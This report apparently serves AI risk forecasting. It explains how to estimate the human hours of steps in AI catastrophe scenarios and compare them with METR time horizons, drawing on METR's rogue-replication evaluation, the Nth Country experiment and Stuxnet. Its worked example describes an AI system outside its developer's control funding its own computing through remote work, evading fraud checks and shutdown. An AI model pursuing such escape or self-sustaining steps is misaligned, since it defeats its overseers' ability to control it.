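# Estimating the human working time of tasks in AI catastrophe scenarios

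## What human working time measures and why scenarios need it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often express the difficulty of a task in human hours. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, have AI systems attempt the same tasks, and record how long a task can be before the systems start to fail. Some forecasts then compare that length with the number of hours skilled people would need for the tasks a catastrophe would require. The second number is harder to estimate because nobody has done those tasks.

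In this report, a *scenario* is a described course of events in which AI systems cause a catastrophe, and a *step* is a part of a scenario with a stated start, finish and test of success. *Working time* is the hours of human labour that go into a task, summed over everyone who works on it. *Calendar time* is the time from start to finish, whether or not anyone is working. Five people who each work eight hours a day for ten days spend 400 hours of working time and ten days of calendar time. If they then wait two weeks for a delivery, only the calendar time increases. A *timed baseline* is the measured time a person took to do the task. An AI system's *time horizon* is the human working time of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, here always 50%.

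### The time-horizon method

The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. They paid professionals with around five years' experience to do most of the tasks, collected more than 800 timed baselines, and rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had only researchers' estimates, and all the human times contain some error. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times. For each system, the team fitted the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at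 zero. The fit gives β, the steepness of the curve, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the system has a 50% chance of success. The time horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was about 110 minutes.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI system works. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A scenario step at the horizon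 may therefore be one that the system never completes, however often it tries.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors came to each task with little or no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few issues from METR's own code base, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. An hour count is therefore close to meaningless without a *reference worker*, the person whose hours are counted, specified by skill and prior knowledge of the project.

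On the tasks tested so far, difficulty for AI systems mostly rises with human working time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. He found the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. This is fairly encouraging for using the scale on long tasks, since the flat stretch is at the short end. But the finding doesn't cover steps of hundreds of hours, because METR has had no tasks that long.

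The kind of task is a bigger worry than its length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: software scores the results, no other agents cooperate or compete, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He concludes that the benchmark is almost uninformative about large-scale risk. That goes too far, because a system that can't do a clean 20-hour task is unlikely to manage a messy one of the same length. But we can't safely infer from success on clean tasks that a system could carry out most catastrophe scenarios, where somebody is trying to stop it and a mistake can end the attempt.

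Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. He is right when a company is deciding whether to hand over its work. But an even chance of causing a catastrophe is already alarming, though a scenario with many consecutive steps happens only if every step succeeds.

### From t-AGI to one working month

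The idea of grading AI systems by human time is older than METR's measurements. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) wanted to replace the single threshold of "artificial general intelligence" with a continuous scale. He defined a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t. A one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI at problem sets or most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would be better at founding a startup, supervising a large project or making a new scientific discovery. He thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects almost always break down into subtasks that do not require the full context.

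One commenter replied that the length of a task matters less than what the person does in that time. AI systems might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which might take a person a month, but language models might remain unable to do a month's work on the principles of a new kind of laser sensor, using concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI systems would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected them to do so closer together than one would think without the framework. Nobody has settled this disagreement, and it affects every estimate of a scenario's hours, because two steps of 300 hours each may not be equally hard for a machine.

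METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and nobody could trivially split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them side by side. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task if each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The figure to compare with a time horizon is therefore the hours of a scenario's longest *indivisible step*, not its total hours. An indivisible step is one that cannot be split into shorter, separately checkable tasks without losing what makes it hard.

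Kwa and colleagues used Ngo's month as their forecast target and converted it to 167 working hours, about a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. They chose a month because of Ngo's list of what a one-month AGI could do, and because new employees begin to make up for the cost of their training after roughly a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might learn the context of a job as an employee does. They added that they could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

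Both reasons for the one-month level concern employment and the general reach of a system, and neither comes from breaking a catastrophe into steps and adding up the working time. A given scenario could require 50 hours or 5,000, and the one-month level would be the same. It is a placeholder until someone does the estimate.

### A safety judgement without an hour count

In an evaluation published in November 2025, METR used time horizons to judge whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, or others that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, could bring about either of two precursors to an AI takeover. One was the automation of AI research, in which AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise set off a rapid increase in capabilities. The other was *rogue replication*, in which AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to run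 independently of people, and can evade attempts to shut them down.

The model's measured horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times to estimate a starting horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It projected each estimate forward from 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. As a worst case, METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. After allowing for other extrapolation methods, it set a general upper bound of 20 hours, assuming no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing would break the trend. Confidential information from OpenAI, which METR could not independently verify, made it more confident in the bound.

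METR judged, on qualitative grounds, that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what either threat requires. It listed tasks that it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it or setting up a language-model service that survives hardware failures, and pointed out that a system with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at them more often than not. METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it on two tasks of about this length, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game, and they failed all five attempts at each. METR also argued that AI agents do worse in the real world than on benchmarks. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine, and experienced programmers in an early 2025 trial had gained little or nothing from AI tools.

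METR came close to calculating a limit on how much AI could speed up AI research. Suppose an AI system writes code instantly, but a person must still read, correct and understand it. If this checking takes a fraction r of the time the person would have needed to write the code, the work can speed up by at most 1/r. METR thought r probably exceeds a tenth in at least some areas, which would rule out a tenfold gain there unless people largely stop checking. The 80% horizon was only about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so AI did not seem reliable enough for that. METR argued more loosely that rogue replication would demand much more complex operations, and much more reliability, than the benchmark does, because the AI would have to hide from fraud-prevention teams and the police.

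These arguments are sensible, and the judgement may well have been correct. But METR's report gives no hour count for either threat, so although the other side of the comparison is stated to the nearest five minutes, a reader cannot tell how wide the safety margin was. A 20-hour bound leaves almost no room if the hardest indivisible step of rogue replication would take skilled people 30 hours, but a great deal if it would take them 3,000. METR's reasoning would read the same in both cases, but the date a forecast gives for the danger depends on which is true.

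The missing number soon mattered more. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was double the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. OpenAI's model was therefore near six hours, well within the projection. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. This did not refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI, but it meant that another developer's model had exceeded the worst case for April and possibly the 20-hour bound.

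METR's measurements may have reached their limit. When METR published the Mythos result, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons take contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did badly on some tasks that call for judgement. For example, AI systems designed evaluations for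 METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Figures from real work are lower than the benchmark would suggest. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that the task length at which the agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most. Part of the gap may come from whose working time is estimated. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task that takes them three hours could take a contractor 15 or more.

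For the automation of AI research, direct measurement has begun to replace estimates of human working time. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found benchmark scores rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Staff with access to the strongest internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. That estimate is above METR's tenfold mark, but it comes from informal polls and interviews, and the models themselves improved far more slowly. Researchers still have to estimate the human working time for rogue replication, because nobody can responsibly let an AI system escape in order to time it.

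### An example and four ways to estimate it

In one step of the rogue replication threat, for example, an AI system operating outside its developer's control succeeds if it earns enough from remote work to pay for its computing for a full year. Parts of this step are familiar, since many people live on remote work. The step is hard because the system has no legal identity and payment companies look for such customers. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done the whole step under those conditions.

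In the example, the size of the bill, the rates of pay and the share of time that earns nothing are assumptions made for illustration, and they describe no real system. For comparison, OpenAI put the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, which would come to $876,000 over a year. A frugal system might spend much less. The calendar time is a year by definition, but the working time is unknown. Much of it may consist of short, unrelated jobs. If so, the figure to compare with a time horizon is the length of the work that remains after someone has split those jobs off.

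An estimator can approach that figure in four ways. The first is to look at comparable human projects, finding how many hours people put into building a remote business with about this income and how the step differs from what they did. Where no ordinary project comes close, the estimator can take the duration and headcount of past campaigns by people who also had to earn money and stay hidden, and convert them into hours. The third way is to ask experts, in this case freelancers and fraud investigators, how long they think the step would take. The fourth is to calculate the hours by dividing the bill by what an hour of work earns, then adding the hours that earn nothing.

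## Dividing a scenario into steps that can be timed

All four methods need a description of the work before anyone can estimate how long it takes. "Earn money online for a year" is too vague. One estimator may picture a programmer with loyal clients and another a stranger whose accounts keep getting closed, and their answers will differ because they estimated different tasks. To prevent this, the estimator lists the scenario's steps, defines where each step ends and how to test whether it succeeded, and specifies the reference worker and that worker's tools. It makes sense to decide which number the forecast needs only after this is done.

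### The list, the finish line and the test

The list of steps follows the scenario in order and contains only what has to happen. Leaving out a necessary step makes the total time too low. For rogue replication, most of the list comes from METR's definition, which requires the AI system to acquire computing, keep paying for it, and evade attempts to shut it down. Paying for the computing can be a step because an outsider could tell when it began, when it ended and whether it worked. Evading shutdown has no defined end, so the estimator has to turn it into a step by specifying a period and an opponent, for example staying online for a year while the developer searches for the system. If the scenario could go forward by several routes, each route needs its own list, because adding up alternatives makes the total too high.

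A step's starting conditions need to be defined as carefully as its end point. Kwa and colleagues changed a task in which people search a folder of documents for one fact. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling people which report to look for. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53. The success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, also rose, from 34% to 50%, apparently because the original wording had led it to search for a phrase that the files didn't contain. This is only one task, but it shows that a small change in starting conditions can make a task much slower for people and easier for an AI system. For each step in a scenario, the estimator should therefore list the money, accounts, contacts and information that the AI system starts with.

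A vaguely defined end point causes similar problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Timing such a task until the code works gives fewer hours than timing it until the project would accept the code.

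It also matters who applies the test. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade fixes to METR's own code, different maintainers' grades correlated at 88 to 91%, but outside contractors' grades at only 50 to 60%. A test that needs expert judgement should therefore specify which expert applies it. Payment is easier to judge, since a bill is either paid or not, but the wording still matters. For example, an AI system that stole the money to pay for its computers would pass a test of whether they were still running, without having done the step.

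Some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no natural finish. For these tasks, Kwa and colleagues gave people eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. An estimator can similarly choose the level of performance that the scenario requires and estimate how long a person would take to reach it.

### The reference worker and the tools

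The 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and maintainers is based on only four fixes. The table gives the times Kwa and colleagues recorded, along with the ratio and difference calculated from them. The grade is the maintainers' rating of the contractor's fix, where 1 means they could accept it unchanged.

| Fix | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
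| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Issue 9-2 (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The ratios vary a lot, but contractors needed between 64 and 93 more minutes than the maintainer whether the maintainer had needed five minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a multiplier, and a fixed amount matters less as the task gets longer. One forecaster guesses that a month of work that depends on inside knowledge would take a newcomer about two months, or six in a very tricky field, rather than the 5 to 18 months these ratios would imply. Four short fixes in one code base are too few to establish this, and the lowest ratio is too low because the contractor's fix was graded 0.25, which means it still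 needed changes. Even so, multiplying a 1,000-hour estimate by 18 would be hard to defend.

The AI results fit the contractors' times better, though not perfectly. Issue 11 only required short comments in ten files, but no AI model completed it in about 30 attempts. The strongest of the three models, o1, had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so this would be strange if the task took five minutes but not if it took 93. But one model succeeded every time on Issue 9-2, and o1 nearly every time, even though the task took a contractor 69 minutes.

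Contractors also often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, whereas AI models could use the tools but had trouble navigating the larger code base. An estimate should still include the time that the reference worker would spend looking up how standard tools work. METR's own times include such hours, so an estimate without them wouldn't be on the same scale as METR's time horizons. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

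For a comparison with those horizons, the estimate should therefore be for a worker like METR's contractors, who were experienced but new to the project. A METR researcher has pointed out that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Estimates for a top engineer, or for someone who already knows the project well, will be lower.

The worker's tools can change the time estimate just as much. On most of METR's tasks, people worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and the researchers threw out attempts that used forbidden AI assistants. On the eight-hour research tasks, people could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues think may have raised the human scores. For a scenario step, the reference worker should have no AI assistant. Otherwise the estimate for an unchanged step would fall whenever assistants improve. The worker should also lack anything that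 the AI system would lack, such as a bank account in their own name.

### A floor of 2,000 hours

In 2025, one forecaster estimated a minimum working time for a catastrophe without listing its steps. The forecaster defined a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths caused by AI systems acting on their own. People would probably need decades or even centuries of skilled labour to bring that about, so one working year of 2,000 hours seemed a safe lower bound on the time horizon an AI system would need. The best AI systems then had time horizons of about two hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would require a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take five years at one doubling every six months. Getting there within six months would require progress ten times as fast, and the forecaster put the chance of that at around 3%.

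A commenter replied that AI systems can already do tasks that would take a person far more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. At 1,000 words an hour, that would take a person a million hours, or 500 working years, but the work can be divided into pieces no longer than a short story. The commenter agreed that a catastrophe would take more than a year of labour, but didn't think it was obvious that any single part would take a year, or even that indivisible year-long tasks exist. An AI system that could reliably do month-long tasks might be no more limited by task length than people are, and the same could conceivably be true of a system that could reliably do week-long tasks. In the scenario the commenter had in mind, the part most likely to require a long time horizon was making an acceptable plan and sticking to it without blundering.

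The commenter's logic is right. A century of labour is 200,000 hours, which could be 20,000 separate jobs of ten hours each, so the forecaster could be correct about the century without having established a minimum time horizon. If the longest indivisible step takes a month (167 hours) rather than a year, the same starting point and doubling rate give a little over three years instead of five. If it takes a 40-hour week, they give about two. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 had also already raised the starting point, cutting the factor of 1,000 to 125 or less.

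But the reply doesn't show that catastrophes consist of short tasks, only that nobody has demonstrated the opposite. Fiction is a convenient example because a bad story does no damage to the next one. Suppose a project has ten parts, each depending on the one before, and an AI system has an even chance of succeeding at each. If it can't check anything until the end, it gets all ten right about once in 1,024 tries. If it can check each part and repeat the ones that fail, it needs about 20 attempts at single parts in all. The figure of 20 assumes the system fails by chance, not because it can't do a part at all. Splitting a step into short tasks therefore helps most where checks are easy and mistakes are reversible. Many mistakes won't be reversible in a scenario where people are trying to stop the AI system.

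The exact estimate may matter less once a step is long enough. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* sets out a common argument that differences in length affect difficulty much more among short tasks than among long ones. If so, a system that can do a 1,000-hour step may be close to doing a 2,000-hour one, and a twofold error in the estimate would matter less for a step of that length than for a ten-hour step. The argument is plausible but largely untested.

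The total hours still help to determine how much computing the AI system needs, how many copies of it must run at once and how long the scenario takes in calendar time. A plan that needs 200,000 hours of work may fail because the system can't get enough computing, or because somebody notices the activity before the work is finished.

### How to tell whether a step is indivisible

Software provides the best evidence that long tasks can be divided into shorter steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked AI systems to rebuild existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks, which is 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. METR was measuring horizons of roughly 12 to 16 hours at the time, so comparing them with that total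 would have wrongly suggested that the job was out of reach. The model may have seen the original code in training, which would inflate the result, but AI systems also rebuilt several programs for which Epoch AI's screening found no sign of memorisation.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes similar results on larger projects. Redwood set AI systems to work on two software engineering (SWE) projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years to complete. With an hour or two of written guidance and an occasional nudge, the systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The post estimates that the time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

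The AI system did well at copying an existing program because it could write tests and keep working until the copy passed them, which catches most bad decisions. A stranger who joined halfway through could work in much the same way, by picking a failing test, checking how the original program behaves, and fixing the copy. The same setup did much worse on an AI research problem, where it made about as much progress as a human would in a few days to a little over a week. That work depended on finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, which the system could not do by running tests. Both kinds of project are long, but software that is easy to check is much easier to divide into short tasks than research is.

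A relay of workers can test how long the longest indivisible part of any step is. Each worker has the reference worker's skills, works for T hours, and passes on only written notes and finished work to the next. The smallest T at which the relay still succeeds half the time is the length of that part. Total labour must be limited, because an endless supply of people could get a great deal done by trial and error. One proposal sets the limit at about 100 times the hours the task would normally take.

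Nobody will run that relay for most steps in a catastrophe scenario, and some steps shouldn't be tested that way at all. An estimator can instead look at ordinary projects that resemble the step and that somebody left halfway through. If the replacement read the files and was useful within days, the work was close to divisible. If the project stalled for months while the replacement relearned what the first person had known, a long piece of the work was not divisible.

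A relay of people is an imperfect guide to an AI system, and can make it look either more or less capable than it is. AI systems can absorb a long set of notes much faster than a person can, so they may cope with handovers that would defeat a human team. But people become familiar with an unusual situation over weeks, and current AI systems are much worse at that. Dividing the work also takes time, because somebody has to decide where one job ends and the next begins, and what the next worker needs to know, which may be clear only in hindsight. The estimator has to count that time, and it may well belong to the longest indivisible part.

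A successful relay proves that a step can be divided, but a failed one shows only that one way of dividing it didn't work. In practice, an "indivisible" step is one that nobody has yet found a way to split, so the estimator should treat its hours as an upper limit on what an AI system must do in one piece. Anyone who claims that a catastrophe contains a year-long indivisible step should be able to say what a replacement worker taking over after six months would lack, and why the first worker couldn't have written it down. The forecaster who proposed the 2,000-hour floor did neither. The commenter named planning as the likely bottleneck but didn't estimate its hours.

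### Work that people do in teams

METR's tasks involve one worker, but most months-long projects involve many people. According to the same researcher at METR, a time horizon measures how much *serial* human labour (work done in sequence by one person) an AI system can replace. The researcher asked whether a system with a three-year time horizon would match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or do the whole job alone. The question had no right answer because METR had no tasks with repeated exchanges between the worker and another person.

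A team's total hours can be a misleading estimate of how long one person would need. If ten people each spend 200 hours on a project, no one person has done a 2,000-hour task. The total also depends on how rushed the team was. A 2019 article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM compares several studies and cost models of software projects. Their figures differ, but they agree that finishing sooner costs more and that, past a certain point, spending more doesn't shorten the schedule. Labour is most of the cost of software, so a rushed team's hours probably overstate what a single person would have needed. However, a single person would also have to learn all of the team's specialisms, which may be a small burden for an AI system with very broad knowledge.

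For a team project, the estimator should record the headcount as well as the hours, and identify the person whose departure would have harmed the project most. Often this is whoever planned and coordinated the work. The hours that person spent on the plan are the best candidate for the longest indivisible part. If several people had to react to one another in real time, METR's scale doesn't really cover the step, and the estimator should note that next to the number.

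### The description of the example step

With the assumed figures in the table below, the example step takes about 4,000 hours. That is two years of full-time work in one calendar year, so at least two people would have to share it. Paid work accounts for 2,400 of the hours, which could be 240 jobs of ten hours each. Each client checks the result, and losing one client doesn't ruin the year, so the paid work is clearly divisible. Much of the unpaid work is too, such as applying for jobs and chasing late payments.

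The remaining work is planning and coordination: choosing what work to offer, noticing that a source of income is about to end, and deciding what to do when accounts close. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this takes four hours a week for 50 weeks. The number to compare with a time horizon is then at most 200 hours rather than 4,000, a difference of more than four doublings. It could be far smaller if a stranger could take over each Monday after reading last week's notes, because the 200 hours would then split into sessions of a few hours each. But if understanding why an account closed requires remembering how the earlier ones closed, most of the 200 hours may have to be counted as a single task.

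The kind of work matters too. The researcher at METR noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and operating it than on software tasks. Freelance websites are designed for people who work this way, so a time horizon measured on software tasks could greatly overstate an AI's ability to do some of the short jobs.

A second estimator can use the following description without changes. Every dollar amount, rate and deadline in it is invented for illustration.

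| Part of the description | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Rogue replication |
| Step | An AI system outside its developer's control pays for its computing for one year with earnings from remote work |
| Start | The system is running and holds $10,000, enough for one month. It has no clients, no accounts and no legal identity |
| Finish | The system pays its twelfth monthly bill |
| Success test | It pays all twelve bills of $10,000 within 14 days of the due date and receives at least $120,000 for work that clients accepted. Theft, gifts and loans don't count |
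| Opposition | Freelance websites and payment companies run their usual checks on identity and fraud |
| Assumed pay | $50 for each paid hour, after fees; 40% of all working time earns nothing |
| Reference worker | A freelancer with about five years' experience of software or similar remote work, no existing clients, no experience of working under these restrictions, and the same lack of a usable legal identity. One person does all the planning; others with the same background join if the work exceeds 2,000 hours |
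| Tools | A computer, web search and ordinary software, with no AI assistants |
| Hours to count | All labour, including failed applications, unpaid jobs and handovers between workers, but no waiting time |
| Numbers to report | Total working time, and the working time of the longest indivisible part, each with an interval meant to contain the true value in 80% of cases |
| Comparison | Set the longest indivisible part, not the total, against a time horizon at a 50% success rate |

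## Estimating from comparable human projects

Once the step has a written description, the estimator can look for similar human projects with records of the labour involved. They choose several, find out how many people worked on each and for how long, and convert the result to hours. The estimator then subtracts the hours spent on work the step doesn't need, adds hours for work the projects didn't include, and uses the differences between the projects to set the range of the estimate.

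### Choosing the projects

When choosing a comparable project, matching the task's end point matters more than matching its field. For the example step, a translator who found her own clients online and lived on the income for a year is a better comparison than a programmer who earned the same money from one employer, even if the AI system would mostly sell programming. Unlike the programmer, the translator had to keep finding work and getting paid for it, which is the hard part of the step.

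The people who did the comparison projects should also resemble the reference worker, so a freelancer's third business is a poor guide to a newcomer's first. It helps to list the projects before looking up their hours, because an estimator who sees the hours first can easily find a reason to drop a project whose hours don't fit the expected answer. The list should include abandoned projects, with the hours their teams spent before giving up. A project described in two sources should be counted only once.

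Suppose a step belongs to the same reference class as the past projects on the list, meaning that they are similar enough to predict it. Then it is equally likely to take any place when the projects and the step are ranked by length. With n projects there are n + 1 places, and two of them (the shortest and the longest) put the step outside the range the projects cover. The chance that it falls inside is therefore (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 50% with three projects and 80% with nine. Most scenario steps don't have nine decent comparisons, so an 80% range usually has to extend beyond the shortest and longest projects.

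### From headcount and duration to hours

Few published projects record the hours people worked. An estimator more often finds how many people worked on a project and how many years it took, and multiplying the two can give a badly wrong answer.

The Nth Country Experiment is an unusually well-recorded example. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, wanted to know how hard it would be for a country without access to secret information to design a nuclear weapon. It asked two new physics PhDs to design one on paper using only published literature, and a third joined them the next year. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects and publishes declassified US records, quotes a State Department notice that describes three physicists working part-time for about three years. Treating that as full-time work would overstate the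 total as nine person-years, or 18,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year.

The true figure was about a third of that. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) lists each physicist's share of time, which I used to calculate the person-years below.

| Period | Physicist | Share of time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1964 to December 1965 | Dobson | A quarter | 0.38 |
| May 1964 to December 1965 | Pipkorn | Half | 0.75 |
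| May 1964 to December 1965 | Selden | Full time for the last six months | 0.50 |
| 1966 | Dobson | Half | 0.50 |
| 1966 | Selden | Full time | 1.00 |
| Total | | | About 3.1 |

Dobson had agreed to work half-time from the start, so even the staffing plan would have overstated his early hours by a factor of two.

The calendar time is also hard to determine. Livermore planned for one year, but the physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, two years and seven months after they began. Frank puts the formal end of the experiment in April 1967, while *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) puts it in September 1968, when the physicists discussed the work openly with the laboratory's staff. Multiplying three people by the longest of these periods gives 13 person-years, more than four times the real labour. An estimator should therefore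 find out what share of their time people spent on a project before multiplying headcount by calendar time.

About 3.1 person-years is a little over 6,000 hours. An estimate for a scenario step should exclude work the step wouldn't need, such as writing up results, but the records give different figures for the writing time. In Frank's report, the physicists say that writing up their results took about four months, or half a person-year (1,000 hours). Dobson and colleagues say that almost half of the three person-years, or nearly 3,000 hours, went into the final report and other documentation. Both could be right if the "other documentation" included notebooks and correspondence. The physicists also warned against subtracting all of the writing time, because writing the report had improved their understanding of the design. A fair range for the remaining work is 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

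The rules of the experiment also added labour. The physicists had to put every request to the laboratory in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised, and spent a great deal of time on the wording. For the first year and a half they mostly worked separately and duplicated some of each other's work. A real team could have avoided much of this, but nobody recorded how many hours the extra work took. On the other hand, the three person-years exclude the time laboratory staff spent on calculations and experiments for the physicists.

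The hours also depended on when the physicists chose to stop, which Livermore had left up to them. In autumn 1965 they thought they could submit a final design in "a month or two", but they took another year. They later wrote that they would have submitted a simpler version if they had known it would take that long. Had they stopped at the end of 1965, the total would have been about 1.6 person-years, roughly half of what it eventually was. The project is therefore a useful comparison only to the extent that the step being estimated ends at a similar point.

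A much larger problem is that Livermore excluded the production of nuclear materials, the engineering and the manufacture, and nobody built the device. According to the National Security Archive, an appendix to the summary report included the salaries of several hundred people in the yearly running costs of production. With 300 people, each year of production would take about a hundred times as much labour as the whole design. The 6,000 hours are a reasonable comparison for a small group of newcomers solving a hard technical problem on paper, but they are almost no use for estimating the work of acquiring a weapon.

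Like the reference worker, the physicists started with no training in weapon design. But they were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, according to the National Security Archive, so less able people would probably have needed longer.

### Labour inferred from the finished product

Some projects have no staffing records, so outsiders have to infer the labour from what the team produced. One example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that was designed to sabotage industrial equipment in Iran. Nobody has officially admitted to writing it. Several security specialists have estimated the size of the team, and some have estimated how long it worked.

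Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) puts the core team at five to ten people over six months. In an essay that year, the security writer Schneier cited estimates of eight to ten people for six months. Kushner (2013), in *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, reports a much higher estimate from Roel Schouwenberg, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky Lab, who believed that ten people would have needed at least two or three years. The control-systems specialist Langner inferred at least six experts from differences between two parts of the code, but without a duration, his estimate can't be converted to hours. The table uses a 2,000-hour year and assumes that everyone worked full time.

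| Source | People | Calendar time | Working time | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 5–10 | 6 months | 5,000–10,000 hours | Core developers only. Quality assurance, management, test systems and server upkeep are extra |
| Schneier | 8–10 | 6 months | 8,000–10,000 hours | Writing the worm. Setting up a laboratory is extra |
| Kushner, citing Schouwenberg | 10 | At least 2–3 years | At least 40,000–60,000 hours | Creating the worm, with no breakdown |
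| Langner | At least 6 | Not given | Unknown | Specialists behind part of the code |

The estimates in hours run from 5,000 to 60,000, a factor of 12. Some of this gap could come from a difference in scope. If Symantec's upper figure of 10,000 hours is right for the core developers, then testing, management and other support would have to take another 30,000 hours to reach Schouwenberg's lower figure. That would be three hours of support for every hour of development. This is possible for a project that needed a copy of the target's equipment to test on, but it is more likely that the two companies also disagreed about how long the development itself took.

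The whole campaign also lasted longer than Symantec's six months. The company found a sample of the worm from June 2009 in its archive and concluded that the attackers had been active for at least a year.

These four sources all describe Stuxnet, so they should count as one comparable project. They may not be independent opinions either, since Schneier's figures resemble Symantec's and could come from the same analysts. They are also expert judgements, which makes Stuxnet a much weaker comparison than a project with recorded staffing. An estimator who includes it anyway should keep the whole range of 5,000 to 60,000 hours, because a midpoint would suggest more precision than anyone has.

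### From the size of a program to hours

The programs that AI systems rebuilt in *MirrorCode*, a set of tests Epoch AI developed with METR, provide a more recent comparison. *MirrorCode* is the source of the estimate that an unaided engineer would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild the 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch AI expects the most complex programs to take an engineer months.

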